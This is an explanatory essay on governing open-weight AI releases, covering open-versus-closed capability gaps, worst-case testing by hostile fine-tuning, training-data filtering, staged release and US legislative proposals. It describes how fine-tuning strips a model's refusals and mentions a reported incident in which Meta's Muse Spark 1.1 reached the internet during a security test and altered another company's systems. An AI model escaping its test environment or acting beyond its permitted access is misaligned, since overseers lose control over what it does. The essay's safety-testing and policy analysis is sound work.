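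In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on August 5 that the framework would leave out open models. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

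Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) described narrower measures against Chinese models, including limits on government purchasing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several analyses in 2026 measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May, but counted an open model as level with a closed one if the closed one was not significantly better.

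AISI compared hacking skills, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered both the general ability and the hacking skills of the Chinese developer's model.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | December 2026 | 177 days |
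| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |

Some of the variation comes from the counting rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open model had come out. Epoch AI's four-month gap would be six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with.

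The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. One plausible reason, suggested by Epoch AI, is that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. CAISI also estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. In addition, closed developers don't always release their strongest models. Raschka's 93 days therefore probably understates how far the best open model trails the best model in existence.

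It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, and its latest figure is shorter. But for general ability, Epoch AI's average gap was about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and its later average is slightly higher. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps of April 2026 as quickly.

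### What a short gap does to both sides' arguments

A short gap makes each decision to publish less important. Suppose the dangerous model in the example would do its 1,500 of harm evenly over five years, and another developer will publish an equal model in four months. Publishing first adds only four months of harm, or 100. The benefits also come only four months early, and are worth about 6.7. Publishing now is then worth

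$$0.9\times 6.7-0.1\times 100\approx -4,$$

compared with −60 before. Publishing is still the wrong choice, but the mistake costs a fifteenth as much.

However, the harm may not be spread evenly over time. A new hacking ability may do most of its damage in the first months, before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. AISI uses "preparation time" to mean the period when defenders can use the best closed models and attackers do not yet have similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders use that time well, a four-month delay could prevent much more harm than would occur in an average four months.

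Defenders may have little time to spare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Getting fixes to Firefox users faster would protect them, but withholding another model with the same skill would not, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

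People who favour restrictions can also argue that the short gap between closed and open models makes a decision urgent, since most abilities of today's closed models could be available without safeguards within a year. But the short gap also makes restrictions harder to apply. Raschka puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a purely American restriction would leave the stronger Chinese model available.

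The effect of a release depends heavily on who would use the model. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher on Raschka's index, 337 to Ergo's 323. Criminals who can use either model probably gained little from Ergo, unless it is better at some particular harmful task, but an American agency that cannot buy Chinese models could gain a great deal.

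The gap also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their best models. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped, the gap would probably widen. A developer that justifies a release by saying someone else will soon publish an equally capable model is therefore predicting its competitors' behaviour, and may be wrong.

### What users gain from permanence

A host's power to withdraw a model is a risk to the people who rely on it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that hosted models can also change without notice, while people who run a model locally can keep the same version. Although AISI is worried about misuse, it lists a dependable model that no provider can change or retire as one of the benefits of open weights. With open weights, a hospital that has spent months checking a model for clinical use can keep using that version.

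Researchers can repeat experiments for the same reason. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, so another laboratory could run the public tests on the same model in ten years. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models whose outer safeguards were switched off, a comparison ordinary customers could not make. Once the developers retire those closed models, outsiders will be unable to repeat that half of the comparison.

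Permanence also limits the power of companies and governments over who can use a model. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that can approve customers can also exclude its critics or foreign hospitals, but it cannot exclude people who already have the weights. Mozilla's report describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone. The model works without a signal, so nobody can cut the farmers off by closing a server.

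The benefit for security is more disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and hospitals cannot adapt that fast. Hugging Face is also unusually skilled at using open models, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

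All these benefits increase the loss from delaying a release. If delay reduced the benefit in the worked example by 60 instead of 20, it would have to prevent more than 54 of expected harm to be worthwhile, up from 18. But most of these benefits do not require the newest model. Researchers who need a model that stays the same can use last year's, and the farmers' model is small enough for a phone. Defenders have a stronger case for immediate access, because losses during a delay can be irreversible too. A hospital whose patient records are stolen while it waits for a better model cannot make them secret again.

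### When small risks add up

Each release may add only a little risk over the one before, but the total keeps growing. If each new open model makes attackers 10% more effective, twenty releases make them 6.7 times as effective.

This problem comes more from ignoring small increases in risk than from assessing marginal risk. If assessors compare each model with those already published and count every increase, the increases add up to the total. And if each release does more good than the harm it adds, the whole series does too. But an assessor who approves every model that adds only 10% to the risk can approve a very large total increase without weighing it against the benefits. Assessors can guard against this by also comparing each new model with an older set, such as the open models of January 2025.

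The problem is harder when two developers act at the same time. Suppose both finish equally dangerous models in the same week, and publishing one or both would cause a loss of 1,500. Each expects the other to publish and correctly concludes that its own release would add no further loss. Both then publish, causing a loss they could have avoided if neither had.

A developer could avoid this reasoning by counting only models that people can already download. Whoever published first would then have to justify the whole harm. But a developer may hold back, lose the benefits of publishing, and prevent no harm because its rival publishes anyway. Only an agreement between the developers, or a government with power over both, could make sure that neither publishes.

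Harm can also rise suddenly even when abilities improve gradually. Nineteen releases might each help an amateur with one more step of an attack that still fails, and the twentieth might supply the last step. The twentieth would then add most of the harm, even if its test scores were barely higher than the nineteenth's.

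## Testing a model as its future users could modify it

A developer cannot correct every copy of a model after publishing its weights, so it has to find the dangers before publication, including those in modified versions that other people might make later.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Developers have often tested open models by sending them dangerous requests and counting the refusals. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

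Counting a model's refusals can be a misleading way to judge its risk. The released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After further training to remove the refusals and improve its performance in biology, the model scored higher than the experts. The score of zero reflected the model's unwillingness to help, which anyone with the weights can change.

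A developer therefore needs to test the worst version that a capable person could make within a stated budget. Let $A_B(\theta)$ again be all the models someone could make from the weights θ with a budget *B*, and let *H* measure performance on harmful tasks. Testers can try only some of these models, a set *T*, so

$$\max_{\theta'\in T}H(\theta')\le\max_{\theta'\in A_B(\theta)}H(\theta').$$

If the worst result the testers find is alarming, the developer can stop there. If it is reassuring, there may still be a worse one that they did not find. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

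Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker's budget by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would do this before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial starts. A developer that chose the attacker after seeing the results could pick one too weak to cause harm.

### The delay of gpt-oss

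On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 for more safety tests, days before its planned launch. He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo (2025) reported. OpenAI's Aidan Clark added that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

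Some people online suspected other motives, such as embarrassment at Moonshot's strong Kimi K2, which came out the same day. OpenAI did not confirm any of this. It published the weights on August 5, after a self-imposed delay of about three weeks.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train a similar model from scratch. Excluding attackers who could train one makes some sense, because they would gain little from gpt-oss-120b.

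The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that led to success. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles from security competitions. They did not train a version for AI self-improvement, the third category of danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a concerning level of ability in that area and that fine-tuning would add little.

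They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 to judge whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself, since OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to judge marginal risk.

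In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

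The extra training improved the model's hacking ability much less. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. No model could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches, much more than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Better general-purpose software for AI agents might fix such faults without anyone teaching the model more about hacking, which makes these results less reassuring.

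The comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but tested the three other open models as released, and an attacker could presumably have made those more capable too. The comparison with o3 may understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so someone else might make gpt-oss more capable than they did.

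The estimated marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also fell within weeks, while OpenAI was still measuring it, because competing models came out. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it significantly. Soon after OpenAI published the model, other people uploaded hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, which was the first of the attacks OpenAI had simulated.

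### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, using material unavailable online so that no model could have seen the answers. It declined to rerun every test with stronger supporting software because it expected little further gain.

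METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and only partly addressed the sixth, a call for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them.

Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from OpenAI's High threshold. That distance may have been short. METR described o3 as close to the threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. OpenAI also treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, while it was preparing gpt-oss for release. An official deciding whether to allow such a release would need to know the threshold as well as the scores.

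The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions.

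METR noted one important case that the assumptions did not cover. A biology start-up might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the result, and an attacker could then spend their own budget training that model further. Testing gpt-oss against a single attacker would not show what the two rounds of training could achieve together.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals because the knowledge it refuses to share is still in the weights. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but some were trained on data that excluded certain kinds of biology.

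The researchers first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of the documents passed. The strictest filter discarded the rest, while a milder one used a small classifier to review some of them and restore those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The models then answered multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When they had to judge each answer separately, and so could not guess by comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

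O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology text, over 10,000 steps. They still found substantial resistance, more than ten times that of earlier defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it had quickly undone one of those earlier defences.

If a model's weights do not contain dangerous knowledge, someone who holds a copy cannot extract it from them. This protection stays with every copy, including those on private disks, so the developer does not need to reach them later to switch the knowledge off. The holder can still add the knowledge to the model, but has to get it from another source.

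The protection this gives depends mainly on how hard those facts are to collect. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip-hour. The public test and the text collection used in the attack cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running the attack for a few thousand more steps would cost very little. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with thousands of times as much to spend on computing, so *Deep Ignorance* does not show that filtering would withstand that attacker.

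Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking, a defence meant to scramble a model's processing of harmful text, largely stopped models from doing so. But no defence the researchers tried worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the relevant text.

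O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This is a good answer when the user needs a single fact, but a weaker one when a beginner has dozens of papers and needs help understanding how they fit together. A model with general skill in reading and reasoning might provide that help.

Filtering appears to work for specialised facts that occur in few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking skills are difficult to filter out because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the coding skills that make a model valuable to programmers can also help attackers. A developer that filtered out everything useful for hacking would therefore have a much worse product.

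A developer's statement that it filtered its training data therefore means little without a test of the resulting model. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that reduction, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. The remaining half may still have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed much more of the relevant text, but the models were small and not very capable, and a far larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

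The UK AI Security Institute, which contributed to the paper *Deep Ignorance*, says the two most important ways to manage the risks of open models are careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights, including tests after hostile fine-tuning. The two work well together because only such an audit can show whether the effects of data filtering survive fine-tuning.

### Testing before two Chinese releases in 2026

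Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were among the strongest open models of 2026, and both underwent some testing of their hacking skills before their weights were released. The table compares that testing with OpenAI's.

| Model and publication of weights | Testing beforehand | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology and hacking, and outsiders reviewed the method | Below High in both | OpenAI kept its biology thresholds private |
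| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking skills of the hosted model | Well behind the leading closed models | The overall estimate relied on one set of 41 tasks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Moonshot measured its ability to write working attacks | Moonshot reduced that ability | Outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures before publication |

The British and American testers gave Kimi K3 tasks involving known kinds of flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 scored 32% for its progress toward working attacks, compared with 24% for the open model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. NIST warns that the estimate for K3 is less certain than those for other models, which went through more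 tests.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This probably made the test more informative, because the testers saw what K3 could do instead of how often it refused. But Moonshot was still hosting the model, so the testers presumably could not fine-tune it as a future user could. Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI planned to run its wider set of hacking tests once the weights were public. Those tests could help people prepare for attacks using K3 and inform decisions about later models, but they would come too late to affect K3's release.

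Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but pointed out that it was an announcement, not a technical report.

The cut differs from the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. Moonshot could leave hacking material out of the new training but could not change what K3 had already learned. Anyone who wants the missing skill can also start from K3, whose weights have been public since July, but they would have to do the extra training themselves. Someone without the money or expertise may settle for the weaker model.

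### When a published model gets better

A downloaded model can become more capable after its release if someone trains it further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 to a much larger amount of further training and reports improvement in every domain. On a test of long programming tasks that Moonshot designed, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has far more computing power than a hobbyist, but another well-funded company could have done similar work with K3's public weights, and a test of K3 in July would not have measured the improvement.

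People can also improve a model's results without changing its weights, by giving it a browser or better software for managing long tasks, or by letting it try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their fine-tuned gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own machine could make that many attempts in private.

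A developer should therefore leave room between the worst result in its tests and the level it considers dangerous. Let *h* be the worst score the testers found, *u* an allowance for what better methods could already achieve, *g* an allowance for later gains, and *D* the danger level. The developer should publish only if

$$h+u+g<D.$$

Suppose *D* is 80. The extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried on their hacking version improved its results by at most four points, and K3's further training added about five on Moonshot's programming test. If we add nine points to allow for both, a model that scores 70 would pass with about 79 and one that scores 72 would fail with about 81, so a two-point difference could determine whether a model is permanently released. These figures come from different tests and only illustrate the method.

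Once stronger open models are available, an attacker has less reason to improve an old one. A developer might therefore estimate how long its model will remain among the strongest open models and allow only for the later gains likely in that time. This approach works only if stronger open models are released.

### When the tests miss something

A score of zero can hide a real ability. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of 41 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, the highest success rate reasonably consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, would be

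$$1-0.05^{1/41}\approx 7\%.$$

At a 7% success rate, a model that tried 30 such flaws would have an 89% chance of gaining full control through at least one. K3's true rate may well be zero, and the tasks were not a random sample. But a cautious developer would compare the danger level with the 7%, and would need more tasks to lower that figure. With 300 tasks and no successes, it would fall to 1%.

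More tasks of the same kind will not reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless questions in place of the dangerous steps, and its hacking training included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Adding a margin to the score does not help with such gaps. The developer can bring in testers from other fields, or host the model for a time before releasing the weights.

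### When the test budget is too small

If attackers' costs fall, a test budget that is realistic today will soon be too small. Suppose an attacker has $1 million and the cost of achieving a given result by fine-tuning halves every year. In three years, the same money will buy what costs $8 million today. A developer that wants its test to remain valid for three years should therefore spend $8 million on the attack, and more if people are likely to share improved versions.

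Most developers could not afford that for every release, but they can still learn from a cheaper test if they measure the model repeatedly during the attack. If its harmful abilities stop improving halfway through, doubling the budget would probably add little, at least with the same method. If they are still rising when the money runs out, the test has not shown how much further a larger budget could raise them.

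As models improve, some will come so close to the danger level that no affordable test can show a wide enough safety margin. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its current approach. Because the model is hosted, Anthropic could release it and keep monitoring it. A developer with the same doubts about an open model would have to resolve them before publishing the weights, or not publish.

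## Legal powers to delay or forbid a release

A developer with doubts about an open model can keep the weights private, and so far this has mostly been voluntary. It becomes a legal duty when publishing the weights would break the law. Legislators could write that duty in four ways.

| Form | What triggers it | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own threshold | A test result above a level the developer has set | The developer | None outside the company |
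| Waiting period | Any plan to publish the weights of a covered model | The developer, once the period ends | Only over whether the law covers the model |
| Power to object | An official's finding that a particular release is too dangerous | A regulator or minister | A hearing, then a court |
| Licence | Any plan to publish the weights of a covered model | A regulator, who must approve first | A court, after a refusal or a long delay |

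If the regulator does nothing, a developer may publish a model when the law gives the regulator a power to object, but must keep waiting when the law requires a licence. An agency with too few staff would therefore miss some dangerous models under a power to object and delay harmless ones under a licence.

A waiting period does not require any official to judge the model. The developer can offer a hosted version while people look for problems, then decide for itself whether to release the weights. A law based on developers' own thresholds gives them even more freedom, but it can require them to set the threshold before testing, publish it and follow it.

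### Thresholds that developers set themselves

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), all of which publish weights.

Meta followed with a framework in February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would keep it inside a small research team until it had reduced the risk. If the danger was greater, Meta would stop developing the model. Two months later, Meta published the weights of Llama 4. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released no assessment of Llama 4 against the framework and had never promised to. The model may well have been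 far below Meta's threshold, but outsiders could not check.

In September 2026 Toh and Jain noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks in which certain levels of ability trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. Such controls are mostly useful for hosted models. In November, Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, published a framework for open models. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends the release. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. These are recommendations, so Z.ai can depart from them.

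Separate thresholds also give little protection if one company publishes what another held back. Özcan and colleagues describe a possible case from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights were public, scored higher on general tests. R1 may not have been as dangerous, because general scores are a poor guide to a model's ability to help make weapons, but no common standard existed for checking.

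In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A government that set a precise danger level today would therefore be guessing, as a company would, but it would have no sales to gain by setting the level high, unlike a company that profits from releasing models.

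### Staged release since GPT-2

Hosting a model before publishing it is a variation on staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people might use it for phishing emails, so it published the smallest version in February and larger ones over the following months. OpenAI (2024) explained in a comment to NTIA that it wanted to give people time to assess the models and to evaluate the effects after each stage. It saw no significant misuse and published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November 2019.

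Each stage was irreversible, but people could study a weaker model before OpenAI decided whether to release a stronger one. The evidence of safety was limited, since OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies. The delay was also shorter than OpenAI intended, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own reproduction of the full-size model.

OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-3 in 2020 because selling access would pay for research and a host could respond to misuse more easily. It also found it hard to predict how people would use the model, so it preferred to start with narrow access and widen it later. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the weights themselves.

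These are good reasons for hosting first, but the income from hosting also gives a company a reason never to publish the weights. OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until gpt-oss in 2025. Even if a law ends a waiting period automatically, it can hardly make a company publish its model afterwards.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through a programming interface, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. GLM-5.3 is the model that wrote working attacks on Firefox in October. The staged release gave defenders time to prepare, but a strong hacking tool still became public.

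Özcan and colleagues propose making the stages depend on the model's risk, with most models left open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest either letting only verified researchers download it, as some medical databases do with their data, or letting people experiment in a sandbox without receiving the weights. The sandbox is much safer because downloaded weights can leak. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, and the weights were on a public forum within days.

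Toh and Jain propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A model's tier depends on its ability, how independently it acts, the field in which people will use it, and its purpose and safety record. The model goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates, and nobody could publicly release the weights of a model in the frontier tier. Toh and Jain would have an independent body certify the tiers, because developers cannot verify themselves and legislation is slow. If "frontier" means close to the best models of the day, a model could drop to a lower tier as others overtake it, and the prohibition would in practice be a long delay.

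### The voluntary federal review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes several of its defensive measures, including a clearinghouse run with industry. The order also asks companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release to test the models' hacking abilities, according to a CNBC report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

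The details were in a framework that officials discussed with AI companies on August 4. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities. Open-weight models from American companies were exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

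Later in August, officials were reportedly preparing to bring powerful open models under the framework. It remains unclear whether they did. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which models it covered, among other things.

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns, and OpenAI delayed its newest models until the framework was ready. The government had also just used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so a company that submits a model for testing knows that an official who dislikes the results may have another way to stop the model. The company doesn't know which results would lead to that, because the government has published no standard.

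The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a company can correct a mistake after release if it hosts the model but not if it has published the weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously for that reason. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might not be advanced enough to qualify for review, so Muse Spark might have escaped it anyway. But a company whose model did qualify could have avoided the review by publishing the weights.

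Tests that include hostile fine-tuning account for the fact that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so supporters of the exemption cannot use that fact to argue that such tests are pointless.

### Bills that would let officials say no

Several proposals in Congress would go beyond voluntary testing.

| Proposal | Power over a release | Latest reported status | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
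| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory testing before release | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | Expressly covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary orders to suspend or restrict a model | In House committees, September 2026 | Covered above a computing threshold |
| Senate draft | Power to block a release | Talks stalled, late September 2026 | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power to stop a model | Outline released, November 2026 | Not specified in the announcement |

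The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to a licence. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill falls short of a true licence because it would require testing without setting a standard that models must meet for approval.

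The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, contains the most detailed power to object. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order,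 and could then go to court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats publishing a model's weights as a separate decision from hosting the model. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available for copying and modification, and "releasing a model weight" is an example of a substantial modification. A company that had hosted a model for months would therefore normally have to issue a new report on the model's risks when it published the weights. The Secretary could presumably also forbid publication while letting the hosted service continue.

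The time limits protect developers from an official who forgets or refuses to lift an order, but they don't suit weights very well. To keep a model private for two years, the Secretary would need a provisional order followed by eight final ones, which means seven renewals. If each renewal had a 95% chance of surviving legal challenges and political pressure, the chance of all seven surviving would be

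$$0.95^7\approx 70\%.$$

If an order against releasing weights lapsed even once, the developer could publish them, and no later order could recall the copies. A mistaken lapse matters less for a hosted model, because the Secretary could issue another order. Automatically extending an order on weights while a court considers its renewal would reduce the risk of a lapse without making the order permanent.

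The bill went to two House committees on July 23 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

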